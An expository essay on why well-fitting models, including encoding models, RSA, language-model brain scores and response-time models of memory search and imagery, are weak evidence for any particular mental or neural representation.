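A linear model learns from 90 per cent of the numbers to predict the 17 voxels from the five digits. For each of the remaining 10,000 numbers, the test ranks all 10,000 actual patterns by how closely they match the model's prediction. The score is 1 if the number's own pattern ranks first and nearly 0 if it ranks last. With so many numbers, the model's average score of 0.70 is far above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

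The prediction succeeds because both codes depend on how big the number is. The leftmost binary digit is 1 for every number from 65,536 upwards and 0 for the rest. Most numbers that large begin with 7, 8 or 9 in decimal, so the first decimal digit correlates with this voxel at about 0.82. The rightmost binary digit, which is 1 for odd numbers, is much harder to predict. The last decimal digit determines whether a number is odd, but a linear model can use only the size of that digit. Odd digits average 5 and even digits average 4, so the correlation is only 0.17. Someone who knew only the leftmost binary digit and guessed at random among the numbers that share it would score 0.73 on average. A score of 0.70 therefore requires little more than a rough idea of the number's size.

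The result does rule out an arbitrary relation between the voxels and the decimal digits. If each number had received its 17-digit pattern at random, the training set would not help with the other numbers, and the average would fall to about 0.5. But a region could use any of a great many codes that vary systematically with the decimal digits, and the model would beat chance on most of them.

The same problem arises with real brains. Fernandino and colleagues (2016) described words by people's ratings of five attributes (colour, motion, sound, shape and action) and used the ratings to predict activity in areas involved in meaning, with 61 per cent accuracy. They inferred that these areas encode combinations of sensory and motor attributes. But the ratings would also predict the activity if the areas encoded which words tend to occur together, because words for colourful or noisy things tend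 to occur in similar contexts. The experiment is evidence against the view that the brain's codes for concepts are arbitrary symbols, unrelated to sensory information, but it is not good evidence that the codes are sensory.

A model that scores well below the noise ceiling is missing something. This comparison would show that the decimal model is wrong, because the simulation has no noise and the right features would score 1. But a model that reaches the ceiling may still have the wrong features. For example, if the voxels held the decimal digits under other names, such as a letter for each digit, the same procedure would identify every number perfectly.

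### Different features, identical predictions

Suppose that a voxel's response to a rectangle is 3 × width + 1 × height. This is equal to 2 × (width + height) + 1 × (width − height). A model that describes rectangles by width and height therefore makes the same predictions for every rectangle as a model that describes them by overall size and elongation, so more data will never favour one over the other. This differs from the case of the decimal digits, which were a poor approximation that a better model could outperform.

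Kriegeskorte and Douglas use the term "feature fallacy", coined by Jörn Diedrichsen, for the mistake of treating a model's success as confirmation of its particular features. Most encoding models penalise large weights, which helps a little. Two sets of features that could express the same responses may need weights of different sizes, and the penalty then favours one set. But infinitely many sets remain tied even so. The data can therefore support only a claim about the whole space of responses that the features can produce.

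### Inverted encoding models

Researchers have often overlooked this ambiguity when studying orientation with inverted encoding models. They describe each grating by the responses of several hypothetical channels, for example eight, each of which responds most to one orientation and less to others, as neurons in V1 do. They fit each voxel's response as a weighted sum of the channel responses, then use the fitted weights to estimate channel responses from new voxel responses. The estimates usually form a curve that peaks at the orientation the person saw. Because this curve closely resembles a single neuron's tuning curve, a narrower peak seems to show a sharper representation.

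Liu, Cable and Gardner (2017), in *Inverted encoding models of human population response conflate noise and neural tuning*, tested this interpretation by varying the contrast of gratings. Single-neuron recordings have established that lowering contrast weakens a neuron's response but does not widen its tuning. Yet when they scanned six people looking at gratings of 20 or 80 per cent contrast, the curves from V1 were much wider at low contrast (about 50 degrees, compared with 31 at high contrast, for one choice of voxels). They then simulated neurons with fixed tuning and reproduced the widening just by making the responses weaker relative to the noise. As they reduced the noise, the curve approached the channel shape they had assumed, whatever the tuning of the simulated neurons.

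Gardner and Liu (2019), in *Inverted Encoding Models Reconstruct an Arbitrary Model Response, Not the Stimulus*, explained why. Let R be a table of channel responses, with a row for each trial and a column for each channel, and let W be the weights. The model predicts the voxel responses as RW. Now mix the channels together using any matrix P that has an inverse, so that the new channel responses are RP. Regression will find the new weights P⁻¹W, and the prediction becomes

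(RP)(P⁻¹W) = RW

which is what it was before. Gardner and Liu chose a P that gave every channel two peaks about 67 degrees apart. All their simulated neurons had one peak, yet at low noise the reconstructed curve had two. The two-peaked model fitted the data exactly as well as the ordinary one, and made the same predictions even for orientations outside the training set. So did a model whose channels they had mixed using random numbers.

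Their remedy is to estimate how probable each orientation is, given the voxel responses. The estimate still has a single peak at the correct orientation when the two-peaked channels are used, and the peak's width shows how uncertain someone with only the scan should be. This makes the method a decoder again, so it measures the information in the activity but doesn't determine the form of the representation.

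Supporters of the method replied twice. Sprague, Adam and colleagues (2018), in *Inverted Encoding Models Assay Population-Level Stimulus Representations, Not Single-Unit Neural Tuning*, agreed that nobody should infer the tuning of single neurons from these curves and said this was never the purpose. They also noted that Liu's team had fitted a separate model for each contrast, so the wider curve might have come from the training data, the test data or both. They recommended fitting one model and applying it to every condition. *Attention Modulates Stimulus Representations in Neural Feature Dimension Maps*, for instance, fitted 37 spatial filters to data from a separate mapping task, then used them to reconstruct images from the main experiment.

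Sprague, Boynton and Serences (2019), in *The Importance of Considering Model Choices When Interpreting Results in Computational Neuroimaging*, argued that the reconstructed curves are not arbitrary once researchers state which channels they used. A voxel's receptive field also depends on a choice of coordinates, yet researchers don't consider it arbitrary. They simulated two conditions, one with neural responses 1.8 times as large as the other's. The reconstructed curve was larger in the condition with larger responses, whether the channels had one peak or two.

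This is a good defence of comparing the size of the curves between conditions, but it doesn't support claims about their shape. Sprague, Boynton and Serences themselves describe the curve as one possible depiction of the population's representation. The comparison with receptive fields is also limited, because a tuning curve plots measured activity against the stimulus, while the reconstructed curve plots the estimated activity of channels that exist only in the model.

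### Representational similarity analysis

In representational similarity analysis (RSA), researchers record a region's pattern of activity for each stimulus and calculate how different the patterns are for every pair of stimuli, often as 1 minus the correlation between the two patterns. They put the results in a square table called a dissimilarity matrix, then correlate its entries with those of another matrix, which might come from a second region, another species, an artificial network or a theory. RSA needs no channels or weights for individual voxels, and researchers don't have to work out which voxel in one brain corresponds to which neuron in another.

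Suppose a brain region responds only to how glossy an object is. On a glossiness scale from 0 to 10, a balloon scores 9, a light bulb 8 and a dog 1. The dissimilarity between two objects is the difference between their scores.

| Region that responds to gloss | Balloon | Light bulb | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| Light bulb | 1 | 0 | 7 |
| Dog | 8 | 7 | 0 |

Each object is identical to itself and the matrix is symmetric, so it contains only three separate numbers: 1, 8 and 7. Another region responds to roundness, not gloss. The balloon scores 9 for roundness, the bulb 7 and the dog 2.

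| Region that responds to roundness | Balloon | Light bulb | Dog |
|---|---|---|---|
| Balloon | 0 | 2 | 7 |
| Light bulb | 2 | 0 | 5 |
| Dog | 7 | 5 | 0 |

Its three numbers are 2, 7 and 5, and they correlate with those of the gloss region at 0.96. The two regions have no feature in common, but their matrices are similar because the glossy objects in this set happen to be round. A researcher who saw only the matrices might well conclude that the two regions represent objects the same way.

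Other objects would show the difference. If we keep the balloon but replace the bulb with a ball of wool (gloss 1, roundness 9) and the dog with a china dog (gloss 9, roundness 2), the gloss region's dissimilarities become 8, 0 and 8, and the roundness region's become 0, 7 and 7. The correlation falls to −0.5.

Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues (2022), in *Obstacles to inferring mechanistic similarity using Representational Similarity Analysis*, illustrate what they call the mimic effect with balloons, light bulbs and dogs. They also produced the effect in artificial networks trained to classify images. They took pictures that other researchers had shown to macaques and added to each a small patch whose position indicated the category. They placed the patches so that the distances between them matched the dissimilarities in the monkeys' inferior temporal cortex, an area important for recognising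 objects. The networks learned to rely entirely on the patch, and without it they classified at about chance. Yet they matched the monkey data as well as a network trained normally on photographs did. When the team put the patches elsewhere, the match was weaker.

In a further experiment, the team used only the way the categories nest, not the monkey data, which might be thought to have rigged the earlier result. They gave each category a single pixel that identified it. They placed the pixels for animate things near one another and, within that group, the pixels for faces near one another. A network that relied on these pixels matched human inferior temporal cortex as well as a normally trained network did, and a network with randomly placed pixels did significantly worse. Colour, texture and shape all tend to be more alike within a broad category than between categories, so any of them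 might produce a similar match.

Dujmović and colleagues conclude that mistaken inferences from RSA are likely, not just possible. Their experiments make this plausible, but they introduced the confounds themselves and acknowledge that nobody has identified any that produced published scores. Still, their account could explain why networks trained on photographs often match the visual cortex well on RSA yet behave very differently from people in many vision experiments.

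Some researchers would say that two systems with the same pattern of similarities have the same representations by definition. This is close to the view that a map represents a city because its lines are laid out like the streets. Even under that definition, the matrices must match for more than one convenient set of stimuli, and the gloss and roundness regions match only for the original three objects. The method in *Statistical Inference on Representational Geometries* is designed to support conclusions about people and stimuli beyond those tested. It guards against chance results, but if glossy things are usually round, a larger sample will contain the same confound.

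RSA also doesn't capture how a system is organised internally. In *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment*, Bertram, Dyballa and colleagues trained networks to recognise handwritten digits. For some networks, they changed how the units were organised by adding a term to the training objective that encouraged clustering. Scores on RSA and two similar measures did not change significantly, but the networks differed in which parts of the input they relied on and how well they coped with unfamiliar images.

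A single matrix can support more modest conclusions that are often useful. In Pohl and colleagues' example, if activity differs between ripe and unripe apples but hardly differs among the ripe ones, the region is sensitive to ripeness and seems invariant to the other ways the apples vary. The matrix is a poor guide to specificity because researchers usually average many responses to each stimulus before comparing them, which removes variability that the stimulus does not explain.

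### Brain scores of language models

Encoding models in language research first used features that researchers chose, and now often use features that a language model has learned. Researchers give the language model the same sentences that people read or heard in the scanner, and use the activity of the units in one of its layers to predict each voxel's response. The correlation between predicted and measured responses to held-out sentences is called the language model's brain score. Some researchers take a high score as a sign that the language model and the brain process language in similar ways.

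As *A Low-Rank Space Captures Linear Alignment Between LLM and Human Neural Activity* (2026) explains, a single layer can contain thousands of features that reflect individual words, grammar, meaning, context and predictions about what comes next, and any combination of them may produce the prediction score. A simple feature may be enough. If activity in a region builds up over a sentence, for example, a model can predict it from each word's position. In a story, the topic and the listener's brain activity may both change slowly, so if the test moments are scattered among the training moments, a model can do well by using features that indicate the part of the story. Holding out whole stories or long passages for testing makes this harder.

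*Neural Correlates of Language Models Are Specific to Human Language* (2025) reports that positional information is key to brain scores. Models that read in both directions had nearly the same best scores after the researchers removed the signals that mark each word's position, but according to the paper, this is probably because such models can work out the positions themselves. The researchers also ran the same analysis on three similar networks trained on other kinds of data, and concluded that the brain correlations are specific to human language, which would mean that the scores don't come from the architecture alone.

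The language a model was trained on also affects its brain score. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) compared seven models on brain data from speakers of three languages, using the same analysis for each and predictions registered in advance. Models trained mainly on one language predicted brain activity less well for the others, and the drop was concentrated in frontal regions. This is reasonable evidence that brain scores reflect something the models have learned about language, because sentence length and word rate are the same for every model and so can't easily explain a difference that depends on training.

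*Scaling and context steer LLMs along the same computational path* (2025) measured how well language models predict brain activity and how closely the order of their layers follows the timing of the brain's response to each word. Both scores rose with the size of the model and the length of text it could take into account, and they correlated with each other at 0.54. The match in timing held regardless of how predictable the words were, so predictability alone doesn't explain it. However, larger models improve at many things at once, so the two scores could rise together without either explaining the other.

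Other results fit that picture less well. *Cross-lingual brain-language model alignment is robust but challenges hierarchical and computational accounts* (2026) found that a multilingual model predicted activity in largely the same brain areas in three languages, and that this overlap appeared across the model's layers. If the hierarchy were simple, early layers should predict early areas and later layers should predict later ones. The previous paper concerns when the layers match the brain and this one concerns where, so the two don't strictly contradict each other. But a match in timing is not enough to establish "the same computational path".

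An ordinary brain score can't show whether the individual units of a model correspond to anything in the brain, because the regression can mix them. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) reports a test that prevents the regression from mixing units. The researchers predicted each voxel from only its best-matching unit, then repeated this after randomly rotating the model's activity, which replaces every unit with a mixture of units. The average correlation fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another, and it fell in all 12 models. The original units therefore match the voxels somewhat better than random mixtures do, but the correlations were tiny even before the rotation, and roughly three-quarters or more of each remained after it.

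### Separating rival features

Many of these difficulties come from testing one set of features by itself. Comparing it with a deliberately weak alternative doesn't help much. A model of word meaning will nearly always predict brain activity better than a model of how the words look on the page, even if its account of meaning is wrong. Comparing feature sets from competing theories of meaning is more informative, provided neither set is just a mixture of the other. Gardner and Liu cite a comparison of this kind for colour, in which a model with six channels tuned to different hues explained activity in the visual area hV4 better than one based on the opponent signals that the retina's cones feed into. Such a result makes the worse model less likely to be the brain's code, though the better model may not be the brain's code either.

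When two feature sets overlap, researchers can use variance partitioning to find out how much each explains that the other does not. *Decomposing Brain-LLM Alignment with Interpretable Semantic Representations* (2026) applies it to a language model (L) and a set of interpretable semantic features (S). The researchers fit one encoding model with L, one with S and one with both, and square the correlations between predicted and measured responses:

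- Unique to the language model = r²(L+S) − r²(S)
- Unique to the semantic features = r²(L+S) − r²(L)
- Shared = r²(L) + r²(S) − r²(L+S)

Suppose the correlations are 0.30 for the language model, 0.25 for the semantic features and 0.32 for both together. Their squares are 0.090, 0.0625 and 0.102. About 0.040 of the variance is then unique to the language model, 0.012 is unique to the semantic features and 0.050 is shared. More than half of what the language model explains could equally be due to the simpler semantic features.

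Variance partitioning can also account for confounds. *Explanations of Large Language Models Explain Language Representations in the Brain* (2025) used it to measure what its features explain beyond the sound of the speech and the rate of the words. But the method can correct only for features that researchers think to include, and it can't attribute shared variance to one feature or another. If sentence length and grammatical complexity rise together in a set of sentences, most of the variance they explain will be shared, and the analysis will not show which of them drives the brain activity.

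The best solution is to choose stimuli for which the hypotheses make different predictions. The ball of wool and the china dog, for example, separate gloss from roundness. Dujmovic, Bowers and colleagues (2024), in *Inferring DNN-Brain Alignment Using Representational Similarity Analyses Can Be Problematic*, urge researchers to manipulate images in ways motivated by theory, not just collect additional natural images. Researchers can also keep the stimuli and change the task, as Castaldi and colleagues did when they asked people to attend to either the number of dots or their size.

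"The dog chased the cat" and "the cat chased the dog" contain the same words and have the same length. A model that uses only those two features must predict the same brain response to both. If a language model correctly predicts how the responses differ, it is using either who chased whom or the order of the words. Adding "the cat was chased by the dog" would help separate these possibilities, because it keeps the meaning of the first sentence but puts the animals in the order of the second.

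## Inferring representations from response times and errors

Psychologists who infer representations from response times and errors rely on what Aizawa calls abduction. They face the same problem as researchers who use encoding models, because a model with the wrong representation can predict behaviour correctly. Two models mimic each other when they have different representations or processes but make the same predictions about behaviour.

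### Mental rotation

Shepard and Metzler (1971), in *Mental Rotation of Three-Dimensional Objects*, showed eight adults 1,600 pairs of line drawings. Each drawing showed ten cubes joined face to face into an arm with three right-angled bends. Half the pairs showed the same object in different orientations, and the other half showed an object and its mirror image, so people couldn't answer by spotting a part that only one object had. Participants pulled one lever for "same" and another for "different".

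The time people took to answer "same" rose linearly with the angle between the two objects. It was about 1 second when the objects were aligned and between 4 and 6 seconds, depending on the person, when they were 180 degrees apart. Shepard and Metzler put the average rate at roughly 60 degrees per second. Some pairs differed by a turn in the plane of the page and others by a turn in depth, which changes a drawing in a much more complicated way. People were no slower with the turns in depth, which suggests they were comparing three-dimensional objects, not flat pictures.

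All eight participants said they had imagined one object turning until it lined up with the other. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Shepard took the result as evidence for spatial, analog processes, in which an imagined object passes through intermediate orientations as a real one does. Experimenters later tested for those orientations by asking people to imagine a shape turning and then showing them a test shape. If the test shape appeared at the orientation the imagined shape should have reached, people answered equally fast whatever that orientation was. Otherwise, their response times increased linearly with the angle between the two orientations.

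### Memory search

Sternberg (1966), in *High-Speed Scanning in Human Memory*, showed eight students between one and six digits, one at a time. Two seconds after the last digit, a test digit appeared, and they pulled a lever to indicate whether it had been in the list. They were wrong on only 1.3 per cent of trials, so forgetting can't explain much of the result. The average response time in milliseconds was very close to

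397.2 + 37.9 × (number of digits in the list)

Sternberg concluded that people compare the test digit with the memorised digits one after another. On this account, each comparison takes about 38 ms, and the 397 ms covers everything that doesn't depend on the list's length, such as seeing the test digit and pulling the lever. In a second experiment, six students learned a fixed set of digits and used it for many trials. The slope was almost the same, at 38.3 ms.

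Sternberg also inferred that people go through the whole list even after finding a match. If they stopped at a match, they would need 3.5 comparisons on average to find a digit in a list of six, but all six to establish that a digit was missing. The slope for "yes" answers would then be half the slope for "no" answers, but the two slopes were about equal. Emory University's *Scanning Short-Term Memory* notes that going through the whole list may not be wasteful, because interrupting the search to answer might take longer than finishing it.

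### How a parallel search mimics a serial one

An alternative is a parallel search, which compares the test digit with every memorised digit at once. Sternberg ruled out one version, in which the comparisons run independently and the person answers when the slowest is done. Response times would still rise with the length of the list, because the slowest of six comparisons usually takes longer than the slowest of two. But each extra digit would add less time than the one before, and Sternberg showed that the rise in his data was too steep for this version.

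His argument assumes that a comparison takes no longer when others are running at the same time. If the comparisons share a limited capacity, a parallel search can also produce Sternberg's straight line. For example, the total capacity might be fixed at a level that finishes one comparison every 38 ms on average. With six digits, each comparison gets a sixth of the capacity and would take 228 ms on average if its share never changed. Because six are running, however, the first one finishes after only 38 ms on average. The remaining five then share the whole capacity, and the next finishes after another 38 ms on average.

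The match is exact if the times are exponential, which means that a comparison's chance of finishing in the next millisecond doesn't depend on how long it has already been running. With k comparisons unfinished, each finishes at a rate of 1/(38k) per millisecond. The rate at which any of them finishes is therefore

k × 1/(38k) = 1/38

This is the same for every k, so the gaps between successive finishes have the same distribution as the stages of a serial search, with exponential stages averaging 38 ms. The total search times also have the same distribution. In both models, for example, their standard deviation is 54 ms for two items, 76 ms for four and 93 ms for six. The table adds 397 ms to the average search time and compares both models with an independent parallel search that matches them for lists of one and two items.

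| Items in memory | Serial search, 38 ms each | Parallel search, shared capacity | Parallel search, independent comparisons (76 ms each, plus 359 ms) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 473 ms | 473 ms | 473 ms |
| 4 | 549 ms | 549 ms | 517 ms |
| 6 | 625 ms | 625 ms | 545 ms |

More trials of this kind could never separate the first two models. Townsend (1990) recounts in *Serial vs. Parallel Processing* that several researchers had noticed by the early 1970s that parallel models with limited capacity could produce Sternberg's line. Theorems later showed that wide classes of serial and parallel models are equivalent. Many psychologists still treated a straight rising line as proof of serial search, and some said that the serial explanation was simpler. Townsend warned that if researchers call such results serial by convention, people soon accept it as fact. He also pointed out that simplicity can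 favour the parallel explanation. If practice makes the line almost flat, it is arguably simpler to say that a parallel search gained capacity than that a serial search became parallel.

Response times that increase with the length of the list are mainly evidence of limited capacity. Constant response times are much better evidence of parallel search, because a serial search could produce them only if each comparison sped up in exact proportion to the length of the list.

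### Tests that can tell them apart

Townsend's remedy was to change the experiment. One of the tests he describes uses selective influence, the assumption that an experimenter can slow one process without affecting another. In a search of two items, for example, an experimenter might make either item similar to the test item, which slows its comparison from 40 ms to 70 ms. A serial search takes 30 ms longer if one item is similar and 60 ms longer if both are. An independent parallel search waits for the slower comparison, so it takes 30 ms longer whether one item is similar or both are. When comparison times vary from trial to trial, slowing the second comparison also lengthens the parallel search, but by less than it would if the first were still fast.

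Experimenters have run a test of this kind on five people who memorised two nonsense words at a time. When the test word came 0.7 seconds later, four of the five seemed to search their memory serially. When it came 2 seconds later, the delay Sternberg used, four seemed to search in parallel. Averaging the five people's times would have hidden these differences and made everyone appear to search serially.

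The shared-capacity search gives the same result on this test as a serial search. An item that takes longer to compare uses capacity that could have gone to the other item, so the slowdown is no longer selective. The total time is the total work divided by the capacity, so the two slowdowns add up to 60 ms. A combined effect smaller than the sum is therefore good evidence against a serial search, but an exact sum is weaker evidence for one.

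Interrupting the processing helps to distinguish a serial search from a parallel one with shared capacity. At any moment, a serial search should have at most one item partly processed, while a parallel search may have several. If people process a group of letters in parallel but see them too briefly to identify them all, they should often mistake several letters for similar ones on the same trial. Townsend and a colleague also asked people for a second response to each item, to find out whether they had partial information about it. The pilot data were compatible with the most permissive serial models but hard to reconcile with stricter ones. These methods can't exclude a hybrid search that switches rapidly between unfinished items.

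Nobody has settled the question for memory search in general. Sternberg reviewed fifty years of evidence in 2016 and, according to Emory University, concluded that a serial search of the whole list remained the best explanation. The experiment with nonsense words suggests that the answer may depend on the person and the delay.

### Anderson's argument

Anderson (1978), in *The Status of Arguments Concerning Representations for Mental Imagery*, argued that behaviour leaves the form of representations just as open as the order of operations, which distinguishes serial from parallel search. The dispute he addressed was whether people store what they imagine as something like pictures or as propositions, which are abstract descriptions that can be true or false. The term "mental imagery" can refer either to the experience of seeing something in the mind's eye or to picture-like representations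 that might explain it (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Mental Imagery*). Both sides accepted that people have the experience.

Anderson divides a cognitive model into three processes. E encodes a stimulus S as an internal state, T transforms that state into another, and D turns the result into a response:

response = D(T(E(S)))

Now take any one-to-one recoding f of the internal states, such as a rule that turns each picture into a complete description of it. A program must also be able to compute the reverse, f⁻¹. The new model encodes the stimulus and then recodes it (fE). To transform a state, it converts it back, applies the old transformation and recodes the result (fTf⁻¹). To respond, it converts the state back and applies the old decision rule (Df⁻¹). The conversions cancel:

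Df⁻¹(fTf⁻¹(fE(S))) = D(T(E(S)))

The two models give the same response to every stimulus. The same cancellation lets researchers mix the channels of an inverted encoding model without changing its predictions. Anderson concluded that behaviour can test a representation only together with the processes that operate on it. He also thought the new model could match the old one's response times if its operations ran fast enough.

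Anderson's formula guarantees only that some mimic exists, and critics might doubt that a mind would convert descriptions into pictures and back at every step. Anderson replied that there is often a simpler mimic. His example was people deciding whether a tilted letter R is normal or mirror-reversed. An imagery model stores the letter as a grid of ones and zeros and turns the grid a few degrees at a time until it is upright. A propositional model stores a list of lines, their lengths and the angles between them, along with the angle of the whole letter. It rotates the R by changing only that last angle, also a few degrees at a time. Both models take longer for larger tilts. Anderson thought it no more arbitrary to assume small changes in a number than small turns of a picture.

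The intermediate orientations found in mental rotation experiments are good evidence that the process is gradual, but they don't show whether the representation is an image or a propositional description either, because the propositional model also passes through them. Funt (1983) argued that the linear increase in response time with angle follows from the constraints of parallel processing. For example, if many simple processors each hold a piece of a figure and can pass it only to their neighbours, the figure has to turn in small steps.

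The theorem applies only if the recoding preserves every distinction the original representation makes. Anyone who can tell an R from its mirror image, for example, cannot be using a code that treats the two alike. Behaviour can therefore show what information people keep and rule out many combinations of representation and process.

### Replies to Anderson

In *Distinguishing theories of representation*, Hayes-Roth (1978) replied that the theorem does not support Anderson's conclusions. He rejected the assumption that a reversible function connects the states of rival theories, and denied that propositional models deserve equal credit merely because they can account for data that supported image models. He also argued that differences in representation can affect performance qualitatively.

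Zenon Pylyshyn was on the propositional side of the imagery dispute, but he also thought Anderson had given up too early. He wanted to know which basic operations the mind has and how long they take. Once evidence from other tasks has established this, a theorist can't simply assume that a mimicking model's operations are as fast as the argument needs. *Confirmation and the Computational Paradigm* reports that Pylyshyn considered "relative complexity evidence" the main way of choosing between programs with the same outputs. If people find one problem harder than another, the program should need more steps or resources for the harder one.

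For example, a program that stores numbers as tally marks has to count 15 marks to add 7 and 8, and 1,500 to add 700 and 800. A program that stores decimal digits adds one column for the smaller sum and three for the larger. If people took about three times as long over the larger sum, the tally program could match their times only by counting each mark over thirty times faster when the numbers were large. Such a speed-up is consistent with the theorem, but without independent evidence for it, the tally program would be a poor explanation.

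This answer to Anderson seems right as far as it goes. His theorem shows that response times can't identify a representation if theorists may choose any processes they like, and the replies add that their choice is often constrained. But these constraints were too weak to decide the imagery dispute in 1978. Anderson thought that simplicity and efficiency might reveal whether people use one code or several, but that only decisive physiological evidence could establish the character of any code. Since no model accounted for the existing data, he recommended building models that did, without trying to prove any of them unique.

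### Image scanning and tacit knowledge

Stephen Kosslyn, the leading defender of picture-like representations, ran the best-known experiment in this dispute. In 1978 he and his colleagues had people memorise a map of an invented island with seven landmarks. People then pictured the map and focused on one landmark. When they heard the name of another, they imagined a black speck flying to it in a straight line and pressed a button when it arrived. They took longer to press the button when the landmarks were farther apart on the map. Kosslyn inferred that images have something like spatial extent, and that scanning across more of an image takes more time. *Theories of Mental Representation* explains that, on the propositional view, the experience of imagery is more of a by-product of the representations people use to perform the task.

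Pylyshyn offered a rival explanation that doesn't depend on the format of images. People know that a moving speck takes longer to cover a greater distance. If an experimenter asks them to imagine a speck flying across a map, they may take this as a request to reproduce what they would see, and so wait the appropriate time before pressing the button. Pylyshyn called this knowledge of motion tacit knowledge, because people need not be aware of using it. Their response times would then reflect their beliefs about motion. Similarly, someone asked to imagine a heavy stone and a feather falling might well make the feather take longer, but this wouldn't show that the image of the stone weighs more.

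The two explanations predict different results when the task changes. A fixed property of images should affect response times whenever people use an image, whereas the effects of tacit knowledge should disappear when the task gives people no reason to imitate a movement. Pylyshyn reported that distance no longer affected response times when people imagined a light going out at one place and coming on at another. He also found that the rate of mental rotation depended on what people had to look for in the figure, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the whole image turns like a rigid object.

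Ronald Finke and Steven Pinker produced the best evidence for Kosslyn's view in 1982. They showed people a few dots, removed them, then showed an arrow and asked whether it pointed to where a dot had been. Nobody mentioned imagery or scanning, but people still took longer to answer "yes" when the dot had been farther from the arrow. Tacit knowledge can explain this only if people chose to imitate a movement that no one had asked for, so it is a much weaker explanation here than in the island experiment. But the result doesn't refute Anderson, because a description that includes coordinates could also guide a gradual search along the arrow's path.

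Kosslyn later turned to brain scans and found activity in V1 while people imagined things. V1 has a map-like layout, so this is closer to the physiological evidence that Anderson wanted, although Pylyshyn denied that the activity showed people reason with pictures. People with aphantasia, who have little or no visual imagery, can also do mental rotation. Nautilus' *When Logic Beats Imagination* describes an experiment by Kay, Keogh and Pearson (2024) in which people with aphantasia were slower but more accurate than other people, and relied on different strategies. Success at the task therefore does not prove that a person is using a picture-like image.

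### Errors in visual working memory

A current dispute of the same kind concerns visual working memory, which keeps what someone has just seen available for a few seconds. In the standard task, people briefly see several coloured squares. After a delay, a marker appears where one of the squares was, and they pick that square's colour from a colour wheel. Researchers record how many degrees each answer is from the correct colour. Nearly all the errors are small when there are one or two squares, but with six, some answers are so far off that they look like guesses.

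In 2008 Zhang and Luck modelled the probability of an error of x degrees as

p(x) = (1 − g) × b(x) + g / 360

where b is a bell-shaped curve centred on zero and g is the proportion of guesses, which can fall anywhere on the wheel. When they increased the number of squares from three to six, g rose sharply but the bell hardly widened. They concluded that working memory has about three slots. Each can hold one item with limited precision, and people remember nothing about the items left over.

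Bays and Husain argued in the same year that people spread a continuous resource over all the items, so they remember each one less precisely as the number of items grows. In its simplest form, this theory predicts a wider bell and no guesses. In 2012, van den Berg and colleagues proposed that precision also varies across items and trials. A very poorly remembered item can produce an answer almost anywhere on the wheel. Adding together many bells of different widths gives a narrow peak with long tails, much like one bell plus some guesses. Fitting Zhang and Luck's formula to such data will therefore give a substantial g even though nobody guessed.

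Rival models often differed in several ways at once, so a better fit didn't show which assumption was responsible. In 2014, van den Berg, Awh and Ma addressed this with factorial model comparison. They listed the proposed answers to three questions about how precision works, how many items people remember, and how often people report the colour of the wrong square. They then fitted all 32 combinations of answers to data from ten experiments with 164 participants. The models with continuous, variable precision fitted best, and all six models that researchers had tested before fitted badly. But in the best model, the number of remembered items was limited and varied between trials, with a typical average of 6.4, so the comparison only partly supported the idea of a resource shared by everything in view.

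Schurgin, Wixted and Brady argued in 2020 that both camps had wrongly treated equal steps around the colour wheel as equal steps in how different colours look. Two similar greens are easy to confuse, but once a colour is clearly different from green, moving it farther around the wheel makes it look only slightly more different. In their model, every colour on the wheel gets a memory signal that depends on its similarity to the one the person saw, plus random noise, and the person picks the colour with the strongest signal. When the memory is weak, noise often gives a dissimilar colour the strongest signal. All the dissimilar colours are about equally likely to be picked, so the model produces a flat tail of errors without any guessing or empty slots. The researchers measured similarity in a separate task and then needed only one number, the strength of the memory, to fit the errors.

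That separate measurement is a strength because it makes the model possible to refute. Tomić and Bays measured similarity judgements and memory errors in the same people for four kinds of feature, and found no consistent relation between the shapes of the two. Oberauer then ran another factorial comparison of the main formulas for these errors, and a new combination fitted eight data sets best. It kept the idea that people choose the strongest of many noisy signals but changed the curve that relates the signals to the correct answer.

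In 2017, Adam, Vogel and Awh produced stronger evidence for slots by asking people to report all six colours on every trial. For about three of the six, pure guessing fitted the answers best, as slot models predict. Very imprecise memories can produce answers that are close to pure guesses, so this is strong evidence that people know almost nothing about some items, but weaker evidence for a fixed number of slots. Most models now give a central role to noise and variable precision. Researchers still dispute whether there is also a firm limit on the number of items people can remember, and the overall shape of the error distribution probably can't settle it.

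### Why a good fit is weak evidence

In 2000 Roberts and Pashler criticised psychologists for presenting a good fit as support for a theory without saying what the theory could not have fitted. If a model could match any plausible result, matching the actual one is no evidence for it. If the measurements are very uncertain, many incompatible theories will fit them. A good fit supports a theory when the theory rules out results that might well have happened and the data are precise enough to show that they didn't. Sternberg's claim that the search continues after a match has some support of this kind, since a search that stopped at the first match would have halved one slope.

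Before testing anyone, researchers can use simulations to check how much a good fit would mean. In model recovery, they simulate data from each rival model, fit all the models to each simulated data set, and count how often the model that generated the data fits best. The serial search model and its shared-capacity mimic would fit every data set equally well, which would show that the experiment needed changing. Parameter recovery tests whether fitting a model returns the values used to simulate the data. If the simulation included 20 per cent guesses, for example, the fit should estimate about 20 per cent. A model can pass this check and still give misleading estimates. Zhang and Luck's formula can accurately recover the guess rate from data it generated, but it can also return a guess rate above zero for data from a model with no guessing.

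Penalties for extra parameters help with flexible models, but they can't choose between the two searches, which have the same number of parameters and make the same predictions. Selective influence is more useful because it tests whether each parameter measures what it is supposed to. If Sternberg's 397 ms includes the time needed to see the test digit, blurring the digit should increase it without changing the 38 ms. He tried this in 1967 by covering the digit with a checkerboard pattern, and after some practice, people showed this result. It supports distinguishing seeing the digit from searching for it, whether the search is serial or parallel.

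### Centaur

Predicting behaviour accurately has recently become much easier. In July 2025 Binz and colleagues described Centaur in *Nature*. They built it by training Meta's language model Llama further on text transcripts of 160 psychology experiments, in which over 60,000 people made more than 10 million choices. Centaur predicts a participant's next choice from the instructions and what the participant has done so far. In almost every experiment, it predicted the choices of participants it had not been trained on better than specialised cognitive models did. It also predicted choices well in experiments with new cover stories or an added option, and in some tasks from unfamiliar domains. Its internal activations predicted fMRI data better than those of the original Llama.

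Binz and colleagues presented Centaur as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. Bowers and other critics replied that it is a model without a theory. They reported that it could recall as many as 256 digits, where people manage about seven, and could produce response times of a millisecond. A model that shared people's representations and their limits should do neither. Because these tests go well beyond the choices Centaur was trained on, they are weaker evidence against it as a predictor, but they are strong evidence against treating it as a general model of the mind.

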